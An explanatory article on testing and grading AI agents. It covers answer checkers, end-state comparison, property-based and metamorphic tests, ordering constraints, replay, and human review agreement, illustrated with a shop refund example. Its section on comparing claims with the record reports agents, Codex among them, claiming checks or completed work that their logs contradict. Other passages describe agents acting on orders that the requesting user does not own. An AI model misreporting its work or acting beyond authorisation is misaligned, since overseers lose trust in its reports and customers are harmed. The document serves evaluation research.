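Checkers usually convert both dates to one standard form before comparing them, so "2 June 2026" matches "2026-06-02". "02/06/2026" is harder because an American reader would take it as 6 February, so the checker needs a rule for which convention applies. *Switchcraft* treats the times `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` as the same moment. The Z stands for UTC, the international reference time, but under the standard behind this format, a time without the Z is local. The difference hardly matters for a birth date, but midnight in Berlin in summer comes two hours before midnight UTC, and a refund deadline could fall between the two.

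A checking rule cannot make up for a task that leaves out information needed to reach the reference answer. In another set of prompts, a customer asked for a flight "on the 25th of December", but the reference answer was a date in 2023. The researchers had to add a year or other missing date details to 85 of the 506 prompts.

When comparing text, a checker commonly ignores capitals, extra spaces and punctuation. Chavan did this so that "TechCorp Inc." would match "TechCorp Inc", which removed 10 false fails and left 13 real errors. The same rule is unsafe for money because it deletes full stops and commas, turning both "48.00" and "4800" into 4800. If a service's schema accepts any text as an amount, a refund of 4,800 euros would pass when the correct amount was 48 euros.

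People's names are also hard to check. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a paper on testing voice agents, reports 336 passing calls in which the caller's name matched only by sound. The method, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the later consonants into digits. "Camila" and "Connolly" both become C540, while "Kamila" becomes K540, so Soundex can accept a different name and reject a spelling variant.

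A check with a numeric tolerance t accepts an answer x if it is within t of the reference y (|x − y| ≤ t). Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and in many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison can fail because of a negligible difference. A tolerance of half a cent would prevent this. A tolerance of 1%, which might suit a measured temperature, would accept a 48.00 euro refund that the agent overpaid by 48 cents. For money, it is simpler to count in whole cents and require an exact match. The audit of the voice-agent benchmark found 13 false fails caused by errors in handling tolerances.

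Order matters in some lists but not in others. BFCL's checker marked a book search for "haunted house" and "mystery" as wrong because the reference listed the two keywords in the opposite order. *Switchcraft* compares such lists as multisets, which ignore order but count repeated items. An ordinary set would discard the repeats, which is dangerous for refunds because two identical payments of 48.00 euros would look like one. Order does matter in a sequence of file commands, so *Switchcraft* preserves it there.

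An API call can be correct without an optional field. In one BFCL task, the model left out a page number whose documented default was 0. The reference contained `page=0`, so the checker reported a missing argument. *Switchcraft* accepts an omission only if the documented default equals the reference value. By that rule, a request without a currency is right for order 4417, because the shop's schema defaults to that order's currency, but would be wrong for an order in pounds.

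A correct answer can fail if the checker has a bug. BFCL wraps each reference value in a list of permitted alternatives. In one task, the correct argument was itself a list of three lists of numbers, and the model's answer matched the reference exactly. The checker treated the three inner lists as alternatives and marked the answer wrong because it didn't equal any one of them.

*Switchcraft* tried using a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing, but dropped it because the judge often accepted calls whose values were subtly wrong. It kept a small language model as a fallback for comparing longer phrases, with a threshold for how similar they must be. That fallback may be reasonable for a meeting-room description, but it should never be used for order numbers or amounts.

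### Comparing end states

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, check what the agent's actions did to a database, whereas the checks so far look at what the agent asked for. In each task, the agent talks to a language model playing the customer and uses tools on a practice database. Each task also comes with a reference list of tool calls that solves it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes the scoring. When the conversation ends, the scorer computes a hash of the agent's database, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. It then resets the database, applies the reference calls, and computes a second hash. The trial passes if the two hashes match and the agent's messages contain the required text.

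τ²-bench replays both the agent's recorded calls and the reference calls in newly built environments, which avoids a scoring fault in τ-bench, whose scorer leaves the reference solution's data behind. For the kettle refund, this version of the method would look roughly like this:

```
expected = fresh_database()
expected.apply(issue_refund(order=4417, amount="48.00"))

actual = fresh_database()
for call in agent_calls:
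    actual.apply(call)

assert hash(actual) == hash(expected)
```

Reading the database doesn't change it, so the agent can look things up in any sequence and still reach the same hash. A second refund, a wrong amount or a change to somebody else's order would each produce a different hash, so the tester doesn't have to predict which mistake the agent will make.

Chen cites reports from τ²-bench users that tools whose replies depend on the time can return something different when calls are replayed. Some tools also change the database and then report an error. Depending on how strict the replay is, it may stop there or credit the agent with a state it did not produce.

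The comparison is also very strict, because a hash covers every field. If the agent writes "leaking lid" in a refund record's free-text reason field and the reference has "faulty lid", the hashes differ even though the refund amount is correct. A randomly generated refund ID or a timestamp would also change the hash, so the harness has to set such values in advance or leave them out of the hash.

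In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed trials from several benchmarks and compared their own verdicts with the official ones. On 112 τ²-bench tasks attempted by the model Kimi-K2.6, they disagreed with 11 official verdicts. Eight of these were false fails and three were false passes. On BFCL version 4, with a different model, they disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts. Some of the false fails there came from differences in punctuation or in fields irrelevant to the request.

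In one of the τ²-bench false fails, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added the two remaining fares, 402 and 306 dollars, and answered 708. The database and all five expected actions matched the reference, but the run failed because the reply did not contain the text "1628". The text match worked as intended, but the reference answer was wrong because it included the flights the customer was cancelling.

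One of the false passes shows the opposite weakness. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The expected database was also unchanged, so the trial passed.

An alternative is to check a few chosen conditions instead of the whole database. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that works this way. If g₁ to gₘ are the required conditions and each equals 1 when the final state s meets it and 0 otherwise, completion is the product

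C = g₁(s) × g₂(s) × … × gₘ(s)

so every condition acts as a gate. For the refund, one condition could be that order 4417 has exactly one refund, and another that its amount is 48.00 euros. The wording of the reason would no longer matter. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and all 19 disagreements were false fails. That is a good result, but the researchers tested their own method on their own tasks, so it doesn't establish that the method would beat τ²-bench's on the same work.

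A list of conditions also misses any damage its writer did not think of. If the agent refunds order 4417 correctly and then cancels order 4502, both conditions still hold. The shop can get the benefits of both methods by checking chosen fields in the records that should change and requiring every other record to stay unchanged. Neither method detects an agent that broke a rule without changing any data, for example by opening another customer's order.

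### Checks without a reference answer

Everything above depends on somebody knowing the right result for each task. That is easy for one kettle and laborious for thousands of orders with discounts, vouchers and earlier partial refunds. A property-based test replaces the individual answers with a rule that must hold in every case, and a program generates the cases. For refunds, an obvious rule is that the shop never pays back more than it received. If P(o) is the price the customer actually paid for order o, then for every order

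sum of refunds on o ≤ P(o)

The generator might create an order for a kettle listed at 48.00 euros that a customer bought with a 10.00 euro voucher. If the agent refunds 48.00, the test fails, because the customer paid only 38.00. Nobody had to think of that case in advance. The same rule can run on real conversations after release, when no reference answers exist. Anthropic's refund limit of 100 is a cruder rule of this kind, because it applies the same limit to every order.

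If the refund service rejects excessive refunds, as it should, the database will satisfy the rule even when the agent requests a refund of 480.00 euros. The test program therefore has to check the agent's requests as well as the payments that went through.

A property like this accepts every correct refund but also many wrong ones. A refund of 4.80 euros on the kettle satisfies it, and so does no refund at all. Adding more rules helps: the refund goes to the card that paid, an order has at most one full refund, and a refund never goes to a customer who did not ask for one. Testing many inputs is less practical than in ordinary software, where a tool can try thousands in seconds, because each input needs a full run of the agent.

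A metamorphic test compares two related runs. The tester doesn't know the right output for either run, but does know how the two outputs should be related. If the shop changes the customer's name from Anna Weber to Mehmet Yilmaz and nothing else, the refund should stay the same. If the price in the order record doubles, a full refund should double too. If two customers swap orders, their refunds should also swap.

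The tester must change the name in the database as well as in the customer's message. If only the message changes, its name won't match the one on the order, and a good agent should refuse to pay until it has verified who is writing. The test would then wrongly count that refusal as a failure.

The method also can't show which of two conflicting runs is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives an example of a model answering two related questions inconsistently when its first answer was correct. The test passes if both runs are wrong in the same way, such as a refund of 480.00 euros under either name.

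An agent's randomness can also make paired runs differ when the customer's name has no effect. If an agent gets the amount wrong in 5% of trials, whatever the customer is called, exactly one of the two runs will be wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to look at the transcripts. To show that the name matters, the shop would need to compare error rates across many runs under each name.

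Most of the experimental evidence concerns language models that answer a single prompt. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study that collected 191 such relations from research on language software and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, with mixed results. The 2025 paper reports that metamorphic tests caught 11% of the failures that traditional testing had missed, with a false-alarm rate similar to that in earlier work on language software. The models tested are now old, and none was using tools to complete a job. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) names autonomous agents as one setting where the method could be useful.

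An experiment by Chen on τ-bench agents comes close to a metamorphic test, though Chen presents it as a study of how the test set-up affects scores. The simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English while the task stayed the same. Overall success showed no clear difference. But for one agent, the share of runs that degenerated changed two- to tenfold, and in a second set of tasks the effect of language went the other way. A shop that compared only the final refunds in the two languages could have missed this. Chen also points out that an agent may have legitimate reasons to behave differently in another language, so the tester has to decide which parts of the behaviour should stay the same before treating a difference as a fault. In the kettle example, the amount should stay the same even though the wording of the reply should change.

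## Checking what the agent did on the way

Alice asks an airline's support agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and tells Alice that it succeeded. The database now looks the same as if Bob had asked for the bag himself, and only the transcript shows who asked.

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a rule can go untested. The agent had instructions to identify the user, and the update tool accepted any reservation number, but neither the instructions nor the tool required the reservation to belong to that user. A tester could catch the error by comparing end states, but only after thinking of the rule and writing a task for it, with a reference end state in which Bob's booking is unchanged.

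### Turning business rules into tests

The program AgenTest uses a language model to find such rules. From the tool definitions, it extracts limits on arguments and any order in which tools must be called, such as when one tool needs an identifier that only another can supply. From the agent's instructions, it extracts the stated rules with supporting quotations, then rereads every unquoted passage for rules it missed. It also infers unwritten rules from general knowledge of the business, but discards any whose violation couldn't be detected in the agent's environment.

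The program then rewrites each rule as one or more Given-When-Then specifications, a format that software teams already use. For the kettle, one might be:

```
Given  order 4417 belongs to Anna Weber,
       and the person writing is Mehmet Yilmaz
When   he asks for a refund on order 4417
Then   the agent must not issue a refund
```

One rule can produce several specifications. The airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, if the airline itself cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. The agent may therefore cancel in four cases. It must not cancel in two others, when the first three conditions are false and the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason. A test of a forbidden cancellation has to make all four conditions false, because any one of them would permit it.

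To run a test, AgenTest finds or edits database records to fit the Given line, and a second model plays the customer. The customer may follow one of 67 strategies, such as missing an eligibility condition by a narrow margin or agreeing to a change before the agent has listed the details. Code then checks arguments, data and the order of calls. A model judges conditions about the conversation and must quote the transcript to support its judgments. The program confirms that the quotations appear in the transcript.

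Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench. AgenTest produced 551 specifications and found violations of 89 of them when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when they ran on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three other testing methods together found 26 with DeepSeek and 49 with Qwen. The strategies made a large difference. With DeepSeek, a customer who simply made the request exposed only 6 violations.

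Checking only the end state would have missed about 60% of the faulty runs. Around 40% of the faulty runs left the database unchanged, and the rest of the missed runs changed it to a state that a correct run could also have produced, as with Bob's bag. These are shares of the faulty runs in tests designed to provoke faults, so they don't show how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary conversations.

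With DeepSeek as the model, 45 of the 89 violated specifications came from rules that neither the instructions nor the tools stated, so it would be unfair to blame the model for them. Quan and colleagues count them as defects of the agent as a whole, which the developers might fix by changing the tools.

The method makes mistakes. Human reviewers judged 88% of the specifications correct, but only 80.6% of those inferred from general knowledge. One specification wrongly required the agent to refuse post-office-box addresses. On DeepSeek, the reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the automatic checks reported. The totals of 89 and 121 include only confirmed violations. AgenTest also tests one rule at a time. It missed 20 violations on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that the other methods found, mostly in long conversations with several requests. The study covers only one benchmark and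 two models.

### The dispute over grading the path

Anthropic says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls could catch problems that a check of the end state misses, but Anthropic found this too rigid.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) argues that agents should be judged on how they reach a result as well as on the result. It tests three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks for *corrupt successes*, trials that reach the right end state but break a rule on the way. A model judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. When those trials no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3's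 success rate on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline trials that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags. But most of the checks concern what the agent said, and only 24% to 35% of the errors in those trials, depending on the model, were actions that broke the policy. Their scoring also treats misquoting a policy as severely as making a forbidden payment. These results support reading the transcript, but not requiring the agent to follow one fixed sequence of steps.

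Anthropic's own sample evaluation of a refund agent requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. So both sides accept that some steps are compulsory. But checking only that these calls appear in the transcript would pass an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer's identity.

### An ordering constraint for the refund

An ordering constraint fixes only the part of the order that matters. *Agent-C*, a system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), has separate predicates for the two kinds of rule. *Seq* requires a series of calls to happen. *Before* applies only if a particular call happens, and then requires another call to have come earlier. The shop needs the second kind, because an agent that rightly refuses a refund should not fail for never paying one. For any order o and step t, the rule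 is:

refund(o) at t ⇒ verified(owner of o) at some earlier step t′ < t

As a code check on the transcript, it might look like this:

```
verified = set()
for call in transcript.tool_calls:
    if call.tool == "verify_identity" and call.result == "confirmed":
        verified.add(call.args["customer"])
    if call.tool == "issue_refund":
        assert owner(call.args["order"]) in verified
```

The table compares this check with one that requires four tool names in a fixed sequence: open the order, verify, read the policy, refund. Order 4417 belongs to Anna.

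| What the agent does | Fixed sequence | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the order, verifies Anna, reads the policy, refunds 4417 | Pass | Pass |
| Verifies Anna, reads the policy, opens the order, refunds 4417 | Fail | Pass |
| Verifies Anna, finds that the deadline has passed, refuses | Fail | Pass |
| Refunds 4417, then verifies Anna | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the order, verifies Mehmet, reads the policy, refunds 4417 | Pass | Fail |

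The fixed sequence rejects two good trials and accepts the one that repeats the airline agent's mistake. It would still reject the good trials if it also compared arguments.

The code looks at the result of the identity check because a call can fail. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes two runs of a retail task in which the agent tried to exchange a pair of boots. Both runs passed a check on the calls, but the tool accepted the exchange in only one.

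Some rules require the agent to do something after an action. The shop may want the agent to tell the customer about a successful refund before the conversation ends. *MENTOR* (2026) expresses both kinds of rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, and ties them to the arguments of each call. In its travel example, a distance check counts only for the origin and destination that were checked.

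Quan and colleagues suggest building rules about ownership, argument values and call order into the tools. The shop's refund service could refuse to issue a refund until it has a confirmed identity for the order's owner, and an ordinary API test could cover that refusal. The transcript check would still show how often the agent tries to issue a refund without one.

### Passing by luck

An agent can obey every rule and still succeed in a way that nobody should rely on. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, defines a *Lucky Pass* as a run that passes the tests even though the agent worked poorly, for example if it repeated failed edits or never checked the result.

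The study covers 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to fix a real bug and the project's tests check whether the fix works. A rule-based program labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a test file counts as exploration before the agent's first edit but can count as verification afterwards.

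For each of the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, the program builds the reference by merging several of those runs into a graph. Runs that start with equivalent steps share a path until they diverge, so the graph holds several good routes. The graph never includes the run being scored.

A score from 0 to 100 then combines how much of the graph a run covers with how orderly the run was. One component, coherence, is roughly

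coherence = f / (f + b) × (1 − r / n)

where f counts forward moves, such as from exploration to implementation, b counts moves backwards, r counts blind retries, and n is the total number of moves. A run of 16 moves with 6 forward, 2 backward and 4 blind retries gets 6/8 × 12/16 = 0.56.

A passing run that scores below 47 is a Lucky Pass. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In 42 of the 122, the agent kept trying until something worked. In 41, it made a partial fix, and the tests didn't catch what was missing. In 19, it made a quick fix and never tested it, and in five, it searched aimlessly for a long time.

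The other 15 were valid solutions that took a route missing from the graph. Leaving them out lowers the rate to 9.4%. Even a reference built from several runs can therefore penalise good work, as Anthropic warned.

Calling these repairs "lucky" also goes beyond what the study measured. Sahoo and colleagues did not test whether they were worse than other repairs, or whether the agents would fail if they tried again. An agent that makes a correct fix in four steps without testing it may be careless, or it may have understood the bug. On one task, two of the passing runs supposedly contained no edit to the source code. Either the tests accepted an unrepaired program or the software missed an edit in the log, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

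Such a score is better for choosing which transcripts to read than for failing a trial. For the kettle report, the shop can use a narrower check that the agent opened all 12 tickets before writing the file, so that it can't just guess how many mention the lid.

### Comparing claims with the record

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, told a user that it had checked its work by starting the application, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and inspecting a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the agent's log contained no calls to them. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 255 reports of bugs that appear only after a particular response from the model. The largest group, 108 reports, involved wrong results with no error or warning.

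Code can check many such claims. If the agent tells Anna that it has refunded 48.00 euros, the transcript should contain a refund call for that amount and a reply confirming it. This transcript has to come from the software that runs the tools, because the agent's own notes may repeat a false claim. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn.

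Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a checker that compares the tools called, the arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer with what the task required, without using a model as a judge. For instance, a temperature in the answer must match the reading that the correct weather call returns. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a test that looked for words from the reference and 5.6% under this checker.

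Agents built on 13 models reported results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The models are old, and the software around them caused much of the problem. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. A developer who saw only the false answers might have replaced the model instead of fixing the software.

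Newer agents make unsupported claims too. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build and modify other agents. In one part of the benchmark, 33 runs delivered a modified agent, and in 13 of them that agent made a claim that the logs or output contradicted. In the other parts, nine final reports were unsupported, all of them reports that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. If the shop can check only some messages, it should start with those that report success.

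Free-text claims are harder to match to a log, and a model checking them may accept claims the log doesn't support. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked a model's verdicts on 99 claims by coding agents. A person reading the same logs found 63 unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. They also found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven across 5,851 real coding sessions. That is reasonable for a summary, but a check that starts from the report will miss anything the agent left out. The shop therefore also needs to start from the log and check whether each refund appears in the message to the customer.

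### Replaying a recorded run

When developers find a fault in a transcript, they want a test that fails until they fix it. Running the agent again may not provide one, because the model may not repeat the mistake. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, then feeds the recorded outputs back to the program. One of its six examples is a refund whose amount came from the order number, which in the kettle example would mean refunding 4,417 euros.

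Replaying every recorded output tests the code between the calls, but it can't test a repair to the refund tool, because the tool never runs. *Cut-point replay* runs chosen parts live and takes the rest from the record:

| Step | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests a refund of 4,417 euros | From the record | From the record |
| Refund tool responds | From the record: paid | New code runs: refused |
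| Model writes to the customer | From the record | Runs live |

The test passes if the tool refuses the payment. The live tool must work on a practice database, or the test could send real money.

In all six examples, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, while full replay with the same assertion failed on both. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥", to see which ones the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 were impossible to catch with these recordings because each contains only one input. For example, a repair that blocks 4,417 euros might still allow 480. The examples were also short and used simulated models, so they show that the mechanism works but not how well it handles long, messy runs.

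Recorded outputs stop being useful when the agent behaves differently. If the shop changes the model or its instructions, the agent may ask for information it didn't request in the recorded run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that a replay needs an explicit rule for such unmatched calls, or a frozen environment that can answer them. Chronicle stops with an error if the number of calls to a recorded step changes, but doesn't detect a change in their order. The shop has to run the agent again to find out whether a new model still asks for 4,417 euros.

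## Judging documents and creative work with human reviewers

Somebody has to read the kettle report to find out whether it would help the manager, and two readers may well disagree.

### Comparison with a reference text

To avoid reading every report, evaluators can have an expert write a good one once and then measure how closely the agent's report resembles it. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation relied on such measures for years. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a human translation. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference text appears in the summary.

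If the expert's report contains the sentence "Five of the twelve complaints mention a leaking lid", two sentences from agents might compare with it like this:

| Agent's sentence | Reference words found | Reference word pairs found | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lid leaks, according to 5 of 12 tickets." | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| "Seven of the twelve complaints mention a leaking lid." | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.86 |

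The correct sentence gets nothing, and the wrong one gets a high score. BLEU takes the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and calculates their geometric mean, here

(8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = (5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

The correct sentence shares no word pair with the reference, so one factor in its score is zero. Treating "leaks" and "leaking" as the same word would add one matching word but no matching pair.

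BLEU's inventors meant it for comparing translation systems over many sentences, where such accidents partly average out. Translators also have to stay close to the original, so two good translations tend to share many words, whereas two good reports on the same tickets may share very few. A better similarity measure would detect the paraphrase, but it would still compare the output with only one report. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that a single reference rarely contains everything relevant.

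### The parts of a document's quality

A report is easier to judge in parts. The kettle report contains facts that anyone can check, such as the 5 leaking lids. Its other statements need support in the sources. A claim that customers had to replace their kitchen worktops, for example, should be traceable to a ticket. The report also has to cover what matters, including the one customer who was scalded, and suit a manager who hasn't read the tickets and must decide what to do. Reviewers can also judge whether its style is pleasant or tiresome.

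Reviewers have little room to disagree about facts and support if they open the tickets, and the most room to disagree about style. They also have little room to disagree about coverage once somebody has decided what matters, though people can argue about that decision for a long time. Whether a document suits its reader depends on who the reader is, and the manager can judge this better than a colleague guessing on the manager's behalf.

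Support and coverage need separate checks because every claim in a report can be supported even if the report covers almost nothing. For research reports, Anthropic recommends checking both, and also whether the agent consulted authoritative sources or just the first ones it found. Checking the choice of sources matters less here because the shop gives the kettle agent its tickets.

DRBench Pro tests coverage in fine detail. It has 144 research questions and 44,102 narrow criteria, about 300 per question, each asking whether a report explains one particular relationship between two topics. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04% overall. Huang and colleagues also separate breadth, meaning how many directions a report takes up, from depth, meaning how far it follows each one. This helps developers because a shallow survey and a narrow essay can satisfy the same number of criteria.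 But a language model wrote the criteria from Wikipedia pages, and readers probably don't need a report to meet all of them, especially if it is only one page long.

### Scores, rubrics and comparisons

The simplest form of human judgement is an absolute score, such as 7 out of 10. It is quick and lets the shop set a pass mark, but one reviewer may give a 7 where another gives a 5. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics and scored the same answers. Only 46.7% of their pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. The gaps were wider when the experts' rubrics differed in how finely they were divided or how much work they required for partial credit. This result is rough because it comes from ten assignments with three graders each.

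A shared rubric removes some of this variation and shows the developer what went wrong, but an expert has to write it. *DEER* (2025) reduces the work by using one fixed rubric for reports on all 50 of its tasks, plus a note for each task in which an expert lists what a good report should contain. The shop could do the same with a general rubric for reports to managers and a short note about kettles.

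Reviewers can also compare two reports and choose the better one. They don't need to agree on what a 7 means, and they can notice qualities that nobody put in a rubric. In *CompareDR* (2026), the reviewer sees the request and two anonymised reports, then picks one or declares a tie, both overall and on each of five dimensions. The choices on each dimension help explain the overall one. An overall preference alone is easier to collect than an expert-written rubric, but *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is too coarse to guide improvements.

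The main drawback of a comparison is that one report wins even when both are bad. The shop could use comparisons to choose between two versions of its agent, but it needs a rubric or an absolute score to decide whether either version is good enough to use.

### Expert comparison in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used blind comparison on a large scale. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client as an Excel file.

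For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation received the request, the source files and unlabelled deliverables from a professional and a model, then ranked the deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about 86 dollars in wages. Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the professional's or better, the highest share of any model tested.

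That figure has risen quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's later launches don't continue the series. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2 instead, and the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain neither measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA from GDPval. Brand and Burnham explain that in the original version of GDPval-AA, a language model compares the work of different models, without any human work. Each model then gets an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses that was first used in chess. These ratings can rank models but can't show how any of them compares with a professional. In September,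 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons.

A win-or-tie rate of 84.9% doesn't measure how much of the work was fit to use, and work that lost may still have been usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including the roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work.

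Appearance influenced the results too. GPT-5 had been producing black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A prompt that told it to check its files thoroughly, including by viewing them as images, eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time with slides but only 14% with plain text. Slides and plain text come from different kinds of jobs, so layout can't explain the whole difference. Still, Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the experts compared the work, including whether they judged it as a paying customer would or reacted to superficial features.

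The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised the style could have guessed which deliverable came from a machine. The shop would have the same problem if it compared the agent's kettle report with one by an employee whose writing the reviewers know.

### Rubrics written by physicians

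HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on expert-written rubrics instead. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a study of a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some criteria describe what a reply should include, and others describe what it should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of these criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of those applied described content to avoid. A rubric that listed only content to include would reward a reply that gave the correct advice along with a dangerous suggestion.

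HealthBench also has 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians graded 29,511 model responses against these, producing 60,896 grades that researchers can use to test automatic graders. HealthBench's scoring lets strong points make up for weak ones, which the gate in the kettle refund example prevents. *ClinConsensus* uses thresholds, so a response has to meet several requirements at once.

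A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, again each with a physician-written rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the score, from 0 to 100, is adjusted for length because length can influence automated grading. OpenAI's launch table gives 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. These numbers measure points earned on the rubrics, not the share of answers that were safe to follow. They also can't be compared with GDPval's percentages, which count comparisons with a human.

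Neither benchmark quite matches the shop's situation, where one agent both changes a record and writes a document. PhysicianBench comes closer, with 100 cases in which the agent works in a practice system of patient records. A run succeeds only if the records pass a code check and the agent's reasoning and documentation satisfy a rubric.

### Measuring agreement

Before the shop relies on its reviewers, it should find out how often they agree. Two reviewers, A and B, might each accept or reject the same 100 reports:

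| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 reports, so their raw agreement is 75%. But both accept most reports, and they would often agree even if they never read them. If A accepted 75% at random and B accepted 70% at random, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for agreement expected by chance,

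κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 reports, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.59.

Kappa can differ even when raw agreement is nearly the same. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a finance graduate student checked 300 decisions about whether reports met a criterion and agreed with one model judge on 74.3% of them. A and B agreed at almost the same rate, but kappa was 0.49 here because chance would have produced only about 50% agreement.

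Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly everything passes. If two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 reports at random, they agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0. *Exposía* (2026) reports a similar result for two instructors who graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Their average raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.198. On the criteria for metadata, raw agreement was 0.83 and alpha was 0.00. This doesn't prove that the instructors were careless, since a sample with hardly any bad work gives them little chance to show they can recognise it. The shop can avoid this problem by adding some deliberately poor reports to the sample.

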